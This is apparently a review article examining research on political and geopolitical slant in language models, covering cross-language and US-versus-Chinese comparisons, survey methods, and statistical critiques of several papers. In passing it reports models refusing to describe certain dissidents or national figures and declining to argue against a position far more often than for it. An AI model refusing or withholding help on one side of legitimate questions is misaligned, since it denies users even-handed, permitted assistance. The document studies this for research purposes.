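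Reversal cannot remove every distortion. Guey and colleagues note that if a model tends to agree with one side's claims because their vocabulary is more familiar, the result will look exactly like a political position. Swing could also include a preference for whichever outcome the statement mentions first. The researchers also concede that people rarely talk to chatbots in forced choices, an objection the method does not answer.

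### Eleven models on seven disputes

Guey and colleagues tested five Chinese models, five American models and one European model, Mistral Small. They asked each model about seven topics in English and Mandarin, in both directions, and repeated each combination 64 times, for a total of 19,712 responses (11 × 7 × 2 × 2 × 64). The temperature was zero, but each repeat used an opening phrase and a closing phrase picked at random from ten of each.

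The prompt offered four options and no midpoint. About 8 percent of the responses were free text, which GPT-4o-mini classified. Neutral answers and refusals scored zero. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the models tested, so the researchers had a Chinese model classify the same answers, which agreed with GPT-4o-mini 97.9 percent of the time. On 150 answers chosen to be difficult, a human labeller chose the opposite side from GPT-4o-mini only 4.7 percent of the time.

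The Chinese models averaged −0.746 and the American models +0.12, with negative scores being pro-China. All five Chinese models scored below zero, from GLM 5.1 at −0.35 to DeepSeek V4 Flash at −1.19. The American models fell on both sides of zero, from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at −0.28 to GPT-4o-mini at +0.52.

In Mandarin, all 11 models' averages moved towards China, by a mean of 0.837 points. The researchers repeated the test in Portuguese to check whether any language other than English would have the same effect. The mean shift was only 0.12 points, and only eight models moved towards China, so most of the effect seems specific to Mandarin. The researchers suspect that the training text causes it, though they did not vary that text in their experiment.

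The averages hide large differences between topics. The last column of the table below shows the average of the paper's scores for all 11 models. A negative shift is a move towards China.

| Topic | US models | Chinese models | Gap | Shift in Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternatives to the dollar | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 | −0.6 |
| Tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 | −0.9 |
| Semiconductor restrictions | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 | −0.3 |
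| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 | −1.4 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 | −1.3 |
| Xinjiang sanctions | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 | −1.1 |
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 | −0.2 |

Taiwan has the largest gap between the two groups but the smallest language shift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more pro-US on Taiwan in Mandarin (from 0.94 to 1.26), as did Grok 4.3 (from 1.01 to 1.70). The finding that every model moves towards China in Mandarin therefore holds for averages over the seven topics, but not for each topic.

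On the dollar, American models also took the side that the scale counts as Chinese, by treating China's alternatives as legitimate diversification rather than a destabilising challenge. Leaving out this topic would raise the American average from +0.12 to +0.31, so the average depends on which topics are included.

In the variance decomposition, topic accounted for 9.2 percent of the spread in individual responses, the model's origin for 9.1 percent, language for 8.8 percent and the version of the statement for 0.1 percent. The interaction between origin and language accounted for only 0.5 percent, so Mandarin shifted the responses of Chinese and American models by roughly similar amounts. About two thirds of the spread remained, mostly from differences between models from the same country and variation between repeats. Amayuelas and colleagues find a much smaller effect of the choice of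 model in writing tasks where the prompt specifies the side to argue.

### How much rests on seven statements

The experiment uses one pair of statements for each topic. The 64 repeats change only the words around the statement, so they cannot show how a model would respond to a different statement about the same dispute. The Taiwan pair, for instance, is about how an American defence commitment would affect stability. A model could treat Taiwan as a country and still answer that the commitment would be destabilising. The gap of 1.50 is a finding about deterrence, and a question about sovereignty might produce a different gap.

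With so few statements, small differences in translation could also matter. The English statement about Xinjiang refers to "genuine human rights concerns", while the Chinese version leaves out "genuine". This could account for part of the shift on Xinjiang, but it is unlikely to explain the whole language effect, because answers moved towards China on all seven topics.

Counting neutral answers as zero moves some average scores closer to zero. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite stayed neutral in 57.7 percent of its responses, including 79.7 percent of those on the Belt and Road Initiative. Its average was −0.72 with the neutral answers and −1.70 without them. The first figure is closer to what a user would see on average, and the second describes the answers in which the model took a side. Chinese and American models remained completely separated under either method.

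The researchers also tried statements on less disputed questions, such as whether human activity contributes more to recent warming than natural variability does. Five models scored +2, which matches the scientific consensus, with a swing of zero. This is some evidence that the method detects a consistent position when there is one. On statements about cultural values, all 11 models leaned towards individual autonomy over tradition, so the split between Chinese and American models did not extend to values in general.

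### Why Mistral and Qwen have the same swing

Guey and colleagues use two models to show why net bias and swing need separate scores. Mistral Small and Qwen3.6 Plus both have a swing of 0.22, which the paper describes as identical agreement bias, but Mistral's net bias is +0.045 and Qwen's is −0.73. Net bias is the lean that remains after the reversal cancels the effect of the wording, so Mistral has almost no lean and Qwen has a clear one.

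That description is wrong. The paper also reports raw agreement, the average answer before any change of sign, which is +1.22 for Mistral and −0.54 for Qwen. Mistral tends to agree with both versions of a statement, while Qwen tends to disagree with both.

The matching swings seem to come from averaging over topics before taking the difference. Agreeing with the original statement is pro-US on four topics and pro-China on the other three. Suppose a model answered "agree" to everything. It would score +1 on four of the original statements and −1 on three, for an average of +0.14. Its average on the reversed statements would be −0.14. The swing would then be 0.14, even though the swing on every individual topic would be 1. If the researchers had calculated the swing for each topic and then averaged, Mistral's would be at least 1.22 and Qwen's at least 0.54.

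The mistake doesn't affect net bias, because the reversal cancels agreement within each topic. Mistral agrees with nearly everything, but its average is still close to zero, while Qwen tends to say no and still leans heavily toward China's side. This contrast supports the method better than the paper's own argument does. But the published swings are a poor measure of how strongly each model tends to agree.

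An average close to zero can also result from positions that offset each other. On the South China Sea, Mistral scored +0.41 in English and −1.32 in Mandarin, so someone who used it in only one of those languages would not find it neutral.

### What five models a side can establish

Every Chinese model in the experiment scored below every American model. Ten models can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only two of those separate the scores completely. If origin had nothing to do with the scores, a complete separation would occur by chance 0.8 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the two groups differ on these seven statements.

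This result is much weaker evidence about the size of the difference. The groups are only 0.07 apart at their closest point, between GLM (−0.35) and Gemini (−0.28), and neither score is clearly distinguishable from zero. A new version of either model could make the groups overlap, though their averages would still be far apart.

Because the experiment tested one model from each company, it also cannot separate the effect of country from that of company. DeepSeek and OpenAI differ in model size, training methods and content policies as well as location. Guey and colleagues therefore treat the effect of origin as an association and suggest testing several models from each developer. The experiment included only one European model, which is too few to draw conclusions about European models in general.

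The effect may also be limited to disputes in which the two countries are rivals, since Peng and colleagues found no significant link between a model's region and its partisan leaning on American questions.

### Survey questions about values

*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, by Han and Liu, used far more questions and fewer models. They gave 260 items from the World Values Survey to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek Chat v3, asking each question 300 times per model in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The survey already existed in all three versions, so they could use the same wording that people in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan had answered. The mainland survey had left out some sensitive questions, so the simplified Chinese test lacks them.

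Instead of comparing only averages, they compared the whole spread of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares of answers in each category in two languages, and M is the average of P and Q, then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of shares is from another. It is zero when the shares are identical in both languages and reaches its maximum when no answer appears in both. Suppose a model always answers 3 on a five-point scale in English, and answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half in Chinese. The average is 3 in both languages, but the divergence is at its maximum.

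For most questions, the divergence between languages was close to zero, but each model had a minority of questions on which language made a large difference. Answers in English differed from those in either form of Chinese much more than the two sets of Chinese answers differed from each other. When the researchers mapped all the combinations of model and language by similarity, they clustered by language rather than by model. On a statistical scale from liberal to conservative, models answering in the same language were also close together, and changing the language moved them further than changing the model.

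Language also affected how models responded to persuasion. Before some of the questions, the researchers put short factual passages with a liberal or conservative slant, for example on the economic benefits of immigration or on public concern about it. Conservative passages moved the answers most in English, and liberal passages moved them most in simplified Chinese.

Both studies find that language has a large effect. In Han and Liu's study it clearly matters more than the model, but in Guey and colleagues' it matters only as much as the model's origin. The choice of questions probably explains much of this difference. Few World Values Survey items set China against the United States, and even in Guey and colleagues' experiment the gap between the two groups of models almost disappears on questions about the dollar. The scales also differ, since the first measures how conservative an answer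 is on topics such as family life and the second measures how pro-China it is.

Han and Liu did not pair their questions with reversed versions, so part of their language effect could reflect response style, such as a tendency to agree more often in one language. Their comparison of two Chinese and two American models also shows very little about the effect of origin, because even if origin had no effect, the two groups would separate completely a third of the time by chance.

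The models' answers in all three languages clearly differed from those of the about 6,800 people who had taken the same survey. Asking a model in Chinese therefore doesn't make it a substitute for a sample of Chinese respondents.

### Ratings of countries and leaders

In *Do Language Models Favor Their Home Countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked models more direct questions. In March 2025, they had DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral rate countries, international organisations and six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). They measured absolute bias by comparing one model's ratings of different countries or leaders, and relative bias by comparing different models' ratings of the same country or leader.

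DeepSeek showed little absolute bias towards China. Like the other three models, it gave Russia and China the lowest ratings of any country. Its highest ratings went to Taiwan and Japan, and it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi Jinping. But it showed relative bias towards Xi. Its rating of him was 1.06 points higher than Mistral's, 1.38 higher than GPT-4o's and 1.64 higher than Grok's. Mistral, made by a French company, showed no similar bias towards Macron, whom it rated 0.76 points lower than DeepSeek did.

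For China, DeepSeek's rating was 0.72 points above Grok's but only 0.04 above GPT-4o's. The second difference is statistically significant because each model answered the questionnaire more than a thousand times, but it is too small to matter much. The models had to give 72 ratings in a single reply, so a model's rating of one country may have affected its rating of the next.

These results seem to conflict with Guey and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek was the most pro-China of their 11 models. They used a later version of DeepSeek, which may partly explain the difference. The questions also differ. A general rating of China can reflect its human rights record, economy and foreign policy, while the paired statements are about who is right in a particular dispute with the United States. A model could give China a low overall rating and still side with it on the South China Sea.

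The effect of language is mixed too. In simplified Chinese, GPT-4o's rating of China rose by 0.05 and its rating of the United States fell by 0.31, which is consistent with the shift towards China that Guey and colleagues found. Yet its rating of Xi fell by 0.18. The paper's text reports that DeepSeek's rating of China rose in Chinese, but its table of differences shows no increase. DeepSeek's rating of Xi rose by 1.51 points, a large change that a survey about countries alone would have missed.

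## Descriptions of political figures

Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe people, as an ordinary user might, instead of asking them political questions. The first version of their paper, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, appeared in October 2024 and covered 17 models, two languages and 4,339 people. The second, in January 2025, covered 19 models, 3,991 people and the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in January 2026.

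### Two prompts about Edward Snowden

The first prompt was "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Claude outlined Snowden's work as a contractor for the US National Security Agency, the documents he leaked in 2013, his flight to Russia and his influence on surveillance law. It added that some people see him as a hero and others as a traitor.

The researchers then opened a new conversation, told Claude that "someone" had written this text, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. From five options ranging from "very negative" to "very positive", Claude chose "neutral", which scores 0.5 on the study's scale from 0 to 1.

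Buyl and colleagues settled on this two-stage design after trying variants on 200 people. Models often refused when asked to evaluate someone morally. Starting a new conversation and attributing the text to an unnamed writer made refusals much rarer. Buyl and colleagues kept the template that produced the fewest invalid answers, but another wording might rank the models in a different order.

### Choosing the people

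The names came from Pantheon, a database of 88,937 historical figures. The researchers kept people with a full name who were born after 1850, were still alive or had died after 1920, and had a Wikipedia article in all six languages. They then scored each person's popularity:

popularity = ln(L) + ln(v) − ln(CV)

Here L is the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the person, v is the number of page views outside the English edition, and CV measures how much those views fluctuate. Steady readership therefore counts for more than a brief spike.

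The popularity score required for inclusion depended on occupation. All 234 social activists, political scientists and diplomats qualified automatically. Politicians and soldiers (2,137) needed a score of 13, a group including judges, writers and businesspeople (533) needed 15, and everyone else (1,087) needed 16. This last group, which includes the footballer Romelu Lukaku, makes up more than a quarter of the "political persons". Westerners, especially Americans, are overrepresented and Africans underrepresented.

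Each model described each person once in each language it was tested in. This gave 77 model-language pairs, which the paper calls respondents, and 307,307 responses. GPT-4o compared every description with the person's Wikipedia summary, and the researchers discarded the 14.26 percent that did not match or were refusals. After two smaller filters, 257,417 responses remained.

### From descriptions to 61 averages

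To see which kinds of people each respondent favoured, the researchers grouped them using 61 ideology tags, adapted from the Manifesto Project's scheme for classifying the contents of party manifestos. Most tags record support for or opposition to something, such as the European Union. The researchers added tags for attitudes to China and Russia, and split the corruption tag to distinguish people who fight corruption from people involved in it.

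GPT-4 assigned the tags from each person's English Wikipedia summary. Snowden received eight, including freedom and human rights, democracy, opposition to the United States and support for Russia. He presumably received the last because he is a Russian citizen. If a model praises Snowden as a defender of privacy, its average rating of pro-Russian figures also rises. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that tagging only from English summaries may introduce a Western bias, particularly for subjective tags such as involvement in corruption.

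For each of the 77 respondents, such as Claude in English or Claude in Russian, the researchers averaged the scores of everyone with a given tag. This gave each respondent a list of 61 averages.

### What principal component analysis does

A list of 61 numbers is a point in a space with 61 dimensions, which nobody can draw. Principal component analysis finds the straight line through that space along which the 77 points are most spread out. It then finds a second line, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. A respondent's position on either line is a weighted sum of its 61 averages:

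position = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₆₁t₆₁

The t values are the tag averages after centring, and the w values are weights that the method calculates to maximise the spread. Plotting the two positions gives a two-dimensional map.

The first axis explains 54.7 percent of the variance and the second 11.3 percent, which leaves about a third off the map. The method doesn't name the axes, so Buyl and colleagues interpreted them using the tags with the largest weights. They read the first axis as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, and the second from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. The second label combines foreign policy and economics because those tags varied together, and another researcher could reasonably name it differently.

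Models prompted in English, French and Spanish were mostly on the progressive side, and those prompted in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were mostly on the other side. Google's Gemini was far to the progressive side. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were at the opposite extreme.

### Differences by language

Models described political figures similarly in English, French and Spanish, and were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality, minorities, environmentalism and the European Union. In Chinese, they were more favourable to supporters of China and much harsher on its critics. In Russian, they favoured people associated with Russia, nationalisation and central control, as well as critics of the West. In Arabic, they leaned towards advocates of free markets.

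Different models contribute to each of these averages, so the averages don't isolate the effect of language. According to the paper, only six of the 19 models support all six languages. For instance, the Arabic average includes Jais and Silma, and the Chinese average includes several Chinese models.

In the first version of the paper, Buyl and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by prompting 15 models in both English and Chinese. Between the two languages, 14 of the models moved the same way on the map's vertical axis, towards positive views of supply-side economics and away from negative views of China. The Hong Kong dissidents Jimmy Lai and Nathan Law scored higher in English, while Deng Xiaoping, Li Peng and Che Guevara scored higher in Chinese. Some names don't fit this pattern. The al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri also scored higher in English, and the researchers found no convincing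 explanation for the gap between languages for Princess Mafalda of Savoy.

### Differences by region

Buyl and colleagues also averaged the respondents' scores by the developer's region. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and multiculturalism, and less favourable to those associated with nationalisation, Marxism and Russia. Chinese models were particularly critical of China's opponents. Russian models favoured both supporters and opponents of the United States, which Buyl and colleagues call somewhat contradictory. The Arabic models differed most from the rest. They gave lower scores to advocates of human rights and minorities, and higher scores to people involved in corruption.

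The Arabic group contains two models, the Russian group three and the Chinese group four. The regional averages also reflect differences in language, since Chinese models answered partly in Chinese and Russian models partly in Russian.

One comparison deliberately combines the effects of model origin and prompt language by testing Chinese models prompted in Chinese against American models prompted in English. The 20 people whom the American models favoured most, relative to the Chinese models, were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The 20 whom the Chinese models favoured most, relative to the American models, were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

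With four Chinese and six American models, chance alone could completely separate the two groups' scores for up to about 1 percent of people, or 38 of the 3,978 left after filtering. A single name on the lists is therefore weak evidence, but the overall pattern is convincing because chance would not fill one list with dissidents and the other with communist leaders. The lists don't show how large the gap is for a typical figure. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, as saying that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation".

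### Differences within the United States and China

Models from the same country also differed when they answered in the same language. Among the American models in English, Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. The OpenAI and Anthropic models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini.

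When the Chinese models were prompted in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen gave higher scores to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan gave higher scores to people associated with economic planning. The two also leaned in opposite directions between the United States and Europe on one side and China and Russia on the other. Buyl and colleagues suggest that the models differ because Baidu is aiming at the domestic market and Alibaba at international users. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because the comparison includes only one model from each company.

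### What goes into a score

The first prompt is the best feature of the design. The second makes the score harder to interpret, because each model rates its own text. Suppose a Chinese and an American model both write that a leader "restored order", but only the Chinese model rates this as praise. Their scores will differ although a user would see the same words. The researchers accept this and treat both the text and the rating as expressions of the model's ideology. A fixed set of judges scoring every description would separate the text from the rating, although model judges have reliability problems of their own.

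The score also measures only favourability, so two descriptions of Snowden could both score as neutral even if one framed his case as a dispute about privacy and the other as a breach of national security.

Respondents may also use the scale differently. Scores were higher on average in Arabic and Chinese than in the other languages, and Teuken, a small German model, tended to answer "very negative". Before drawing the map, the researchers subtracted each respondent's overall average and then each tag's average. This removes differences in how high respondents score overall, but it creates a problem for any model that rates everyone about the same, as the invented numbers below show.

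| | Human rights advocates | People involved in corruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical model | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Undiscriminating model | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Typical model, minus its own average | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Undiscriminating model, minus its own average | 0 | 0 |
| Undiscriminating model, minus the typical profile | −0.15 | +0.15 |

The undiscriminating model appears hostile to human rights and friendly to corruption even though it has no preference. The Arabic models have the same profile. They are also fairly small. Jais has 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Silma has 9 billion, while the largest model in the study has 405 billion. The Arabic models' extreme position could reflect real differences in how they describe people, difficulty distinguishing between them, or both. When Noels and colleagues, from the same group, reused the data to study refusals,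 they left out the smallest models, including both Arabic ones, because such models often fail to recognise the person.

That follow-up also shows what the main study missed by discarding refusals. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often on Chinese figures, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT on Russian ones. DeepSeek's refusal to describe the dissident Liu Xiaobo, for example, did not affect its average for human rights advocates. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused on Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions. The evidence on omissions is thin, though, because enough models agreed on which alleged or opposed crimes belonged in the description for only 9 of 57 Chinese-born figures. Gemini also refused less often in the main study than it normally would, because the researchers had switched off its adjustable safety filters. With the default filters on, it refused most often on people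 from the United States and other developed countries.

### Later models

Buyl and colleagues collected answers in November and December 2024 from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5. Developers have since replaced all of these, so the rankings of named models are of historical interest only.

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method in *Democratic or Authoritarian?* and tested mostly newer models, though these were from 2025. They asked eight models 39 survey questions about the current leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether the model approves of the leader's handling of the economy. They scored favourability from −1 to +1, and the table shows how much higher each model's average was for democratic leaders than for authoritarian ones.

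| Model | English | Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In English, the two Chinese models preferred democratic leaders about as strongly as the American models did. This preference was weaker in Mandarin for six of the eight models. All eight rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English, but six also rated democratic leaders higher, which fits Buyl and colleagues' finding that scores were generally higher in Chinese. The results for Claude and Grok are less reliable because both refused many questions.

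Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked a question that didn't mention politics: who is a role model for each of 222 nationalities. A model judge classified 35.9 percent of the political figures named in English as authoritarian, compared with 42.0 percent of those named in Mandarin. The language effect therefore appears with both direct and indirect questions, and in models newer than those in the original study.

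### Do models reflect their creators?

The title of Buyl and colleagues' paper follows from their results if "reflect" means that models from different places tend to evaluate people in ways that match common ideas about those places. De Bie described the match to Dolan in similar terms, saying it was with "what are commonly perceived to be the ideological views of their creators". Buyl and colleagues did not measure the creators' beliefs, survey the companies' staff or examine the companies' instructions to the people who rate answers. Their data list each creator only by company name and country.

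Buyl and colleagues compared Western and non-Western models in English only in the first version, which provides the best evidence that prompt language isn't the whole explanation. Western models still gave higher scores to advocates of human rights and critics of China. But the non-Western group consisted of five entries from three companies, and two of these were the same model, Jais, with and without its system prompt. The researchers say developers may have made different choices about training text and post-training, or views common in the language of the developer's region may have carried over into English because the model was trained on more text in that language. In the second case, a model could have a national slant that nobody at the company shares or intended.

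Some results don't fit the title well. In the same version, the French company Mistral's models were less favourable to supporters of the European Union than other Western models. Gemini and Grok also differ, so having an American developer doesn't imply a particular outlook, though each company's own views could still have an influence.

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different task to challenge the claim that models reflect their home country's politics. It places models and countries on a common scale using votes in the UN General Assembly. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, the United States was the farthest from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and France, rather than China, was the closest to DeepSeek. The paper suggests this is because models favour the humanitarian and multilateral language of UN resolutions, whatever their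 home government's strategy. A model could favour that language and still describe Jimmy Lai much as its home country's newspapers do.

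## Writing tasks that separate model, language and topic

If every model writes about every topic in every language, researchers can calculate how much of the difference between the texts is associated with each factor. Amayuelas and colleagues did this in *Clash of Languages* with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, which range from immigration and democracy to public transport. The models come from nine developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and South Korea. Each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic has about 30 passages, for a total of 73,914.

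### A scale made from the model's own arguments

In each cell, the model writes ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The prompt sets the stance with a word such as "supporting", "opposing" or "regarding".

Software then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each cell, a classifier learns to tell the ten passages for the position from the ten against it. It gives each number in the embedding a weight and adds up the weighted numbers, choosing the weights so that the total, z, is high for one side and low for the other. The researchers apply the same weights to the neutral passages and convert each total to a score between −1 and +1:

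score = 2 / (1 + e^(−z)) − 1

A neutral passage that resembles the model's case for the position scores close to +1, and one that resembles its case against scores close to −1. The cell's neutral point is the average score of its ten neutral passages. If a model's neutral point on immigration is +0.3 in English and −0.1 in Greek, its neutral English passages resemble its own case for immigration more than its neutral Greek passages do.

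The model's own arguments for and against immigration define the two ends of the scale, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what a text in favour of immigration looks like. Swapping the labels "for" and "against" would only reverse the signs of the two scores, to −0.3 and +0.1, and they would still be 0.4 apart.

The classifier is fairly rough. In 94.9 percent of cells, the passages for the position scored higher on average than those against it. But the score correctly ranks a pair of individual passages, one from each side of the same cell, only about 79 percent of the time. The researchers standardise the scores from three embedding programs before averaging them, which sets zero at the average of the whole study. The scores can therefore show that texts in one language lean further than texts in another, but a score of zero does not show that a text is balanced.

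### Where the variance goes

The variance decomposition divides the spread in the scores of the neutral passages as follows.

| Term | Share of total variance | Counted as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within cells | 88.0% | Wording |
| Language | 1.0% | Language |
| Language and topic combined | 6.4% | Language |
| Topic | 3.1% | Topic |
| Model | 0.04% | Model |
| Model and language combined | 0.3% | Model |
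| Model and topic combined | 0.06% | Model |
| All three combined | 1.1% | Model |

The terms below the first row add up to 12.0 percent of the total. Language accounts for 62 percent of that, topic for 26 percent and model for 12 percent, so the model accounts for about 1.4 percent of the total. Model origin can account for at most this 1.4 percent, because the developer's country is one of the ways the models differ.

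The calculation behind these figures has to remove leftover variation from the cell averages. An average of ten passages still contains a tenth of the within-cell variance, here 8.8 percent of the total, so cell averages would differ noticeably even if model, language and topic had no effect.

How the combined terms are assigned is partly a matter of choice. The language–topic term could just as well count as topic, which would leave language with only 1.0 percent. Counting every combined term that involves the model as "model" makes the model's share as large as possible.

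The 88 percent within cells isn't strictly all wording either, because the classifier's errors on single passages add to the spread. The parts of the prompt that the researchers varied on purpose (genre, aspect of the topic and stance word) explain only 6.0 percent of the within-cell variance, and most of that comes from the aspect.

### How many prompts are enough

The same shares show how reliable an average is. If S is the variance that researchers want to measure, W is the within-cell variance and n is the number of passages in the average, then:

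reliability = S / (S + W/n)

For a single cell, S is 12.0 and W is 88.0. Each entry in the grid of languages and topics averages over all 11 models, so ten prompts per cell give 110 passages per entry. The model terms mostly average out, which leaves S at about 10.7.

| Prompts per cell | One model, one language, one topic | Average of 11 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
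| 10 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

In the split-half test by Amayuelas and colleagues, the grids from the two halves correlated at 0.870. A standard formula for doubling the length of a test raised this to 0.930 for all ten passages. Both figures match the table. The paper's figure of 0.40 for a single cell, however, seems to be the unadjusted correlation between halves of five passages. With ten passages, it should be nearer 0.57. Measuring a single cell as reliably as the grid would take about 100 prompts.

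### Prompts that differ between languages

The calculation assumes that wording affects each model independently, but the design doesn't guarantee this. For each combination of language and topic, the researchers drew ten of 125 possible prompts and gave those ten to all 11 models. The Greek prompts on immigration are therefore not simply translations of the English ones. More of them might be about security, for example. If a prompt shifts every model's answers in the same direction, its effect will look like an effect of language.

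According to *Clash of Languages*, prompt effects shared by all models make up at most 45.3 percent of the within-cell variance. Averaged over ten prompts, this comes to 88.0 × 0.453 / 10, or 4.0 percent of the total, which the decomposition would wrongly assign to the language–topic term. The decomposition would also understate the three-factor term by the same amount, because it subtracts wording noise that had already cancelled out between models. In the worst case, language would account for about 3.4 percent and model for 5.4 percent, instead of 7.4 and 1.4.

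The real error is probably smaller, since 45.3 percent is an upper limit. When the researchers adjusted for the mix of aspects in each language, the grid hardly changed. But the aspect explains only 3.8 percent of the within-cell variance, so this result is inconclusive. The paper's headline finding, that language explains five times as much as the model, is best treated as an upper estimate. The reliability of 0.93 also applies only to these prompts, and drawing new prompts for each language could lower it to about 0.6.

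The finding that models have almost no general lean is more reliable, because shared prompts don't distort the terms behind it. The terms for model alone and for model and topic combined are both tiny, so the 11 models, averaged over 16 languages, have nearly the same neutral point on each topic.

### What the language differences look like

The widest gap between two languages is on democracy, where neutral passages in Arabic score 0.71 above the topic's average and those in Japanese score 0.96 below it. Some of the differences are hard to connect with politics. On public transport, Chinese scores 1.2 points higher than Portuguese on average, and Chinese scores higher for all 11 models. On immigration, Chinese scores lower than Portuguese.

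The researchers expected larger language effects on value-laden topics than on technical ones, but found no significant difference. They also compared the neutral points with answers to the World Values Survey in countries where people speak each language. None of the 11 topics they could match showed a significant correlation, although 16 languages are too few to detect a moderate one.

*Clash of Languages* concludes that no language is uniformly more conservative than another. The small language term can't establish this alone, because "for" is the left's usual position on some topics and the right's on others. A language that leaned right on everything would score low on immigration and high on the military, and the two would partly cancel. The conclusion still seems to be right. Reversing the signs in the paper's grid for the military, nationalism, religion and crime makes a positive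 score always mean left. Averaging these scores with those for gender, immigration, climate change and renewable energy then puts every language between −0.12 (Hindi) and +0.14 (Turkish).

The pattern of differences is similar across models. The researchers compared each model's grid with the average grid of the other ten and found a mean correlation of 0.61. They acknowledge that the shared prompts probably contribute to this similarity.

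### Checking the score against human readers

Three people checked the automatic score by rating neutral passages on a five-point scale from "strongly opposes" to "strongly supports" the position. They rated about 95 passages in each of four languages, with two raters for English and one each for Spanish, Greek and Russian, and saw neither the automatic score nor the name of the model. The two English raters chose the same point for 62 percent of passages and were within one point for 89.5 percent.

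The automatic score put two passages in the right order 82 percent of the time when raters had judged one supportive of the position and the other opposed. This figure is based on few cases, because raters judged only five to nine passages per set to be opposed.

Unlike the classifier, the raters judged each text against the stated position without seeing the model's own arguments for and against. More importantly, nobody compared passages across languages. The ratings therefore support the claim that the score tracks slant within a language, but they don't test whether a neutral Japanese text on democracy really leans further against it than an Arabic one. No human checked the other 12 languages.

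### Helping both sides equally

Amayuelas and colleagues also used the passages for and against to measure even-handedness, the degree to which a model gives both sides the same quality of help. Gemini 3 Flash judged 12,318 pairs, each with one passage for a position and one against it. It marked a pair as asymmetric if, for example, the tested model argued one side fully but rebutted the other side's arguments while listing them.

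The judge found 14.5 percent of pairs asymmetric. The model gave more help to the side in favour in 13.4 percent of pairs, and to the side against in 1.2 percent. Asymmetry was most common on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60 to 75 percent of pairs were even-handed. On these three topics, the favoured side supports gender policies, migration and environmental policies, positions usually associated with the left. On each of the other 11 topics, more than 82 percent of pairs were even-handed.

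Models differ much more on this measure than on the neutral point.

| Country | Even-handed pairs |
| --- | --- |
| France | Mistral Large 98.8%, Mistral Small 97.1% |
| United States | Gemini 3 Flash 99.6%, Grok 4 Fast 89.9%, GPT-5.4 mini 83.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 81.2% |
| China | Kimi K2 84.8%, Qwen Plus 78.2% |
| South Korea | Solar Pro 3 79.5% |
| Canada | Command A 78.0%, Aya Expanse 69.2% |

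The score ranges of the American and Chinese models overlap. The two Mistral models resemble each other, and both models from the Canadian company Cohere score low, so the developer may matter more than the country. But this evidence is weak because it comes from only two companies with two models each.

The share of pairs rated even-handed depends heavily on the judge. On 2,419 pairs that three judges graded, Gemini rated 85.9 percent even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2 percent even-handed. Command A, the third judge, rated its own texts 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did. The researchers read 12 of the pairs on which Gemini and GPT disagreed and agreed with Gemini on 11, but no independent human graded the pairs. All three judges agreed on which topics were worst and which side got more help. Refusals favored the same side. The models declined to argue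 against a position 2.9 times as often as they declined to argue for one, and three models produced 84 percent of all refusals.

### American and Chinese models writing about each other's countries

None of the 14 topics is a dispute between countries that build language models. Lim and Röttger (2026) chose such disputes for *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They clustered 13,374 news articles and picked 30 issues about China from American media and 30 about the United States from Chinese media. They then had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3 write about these issues in English and Chinese.

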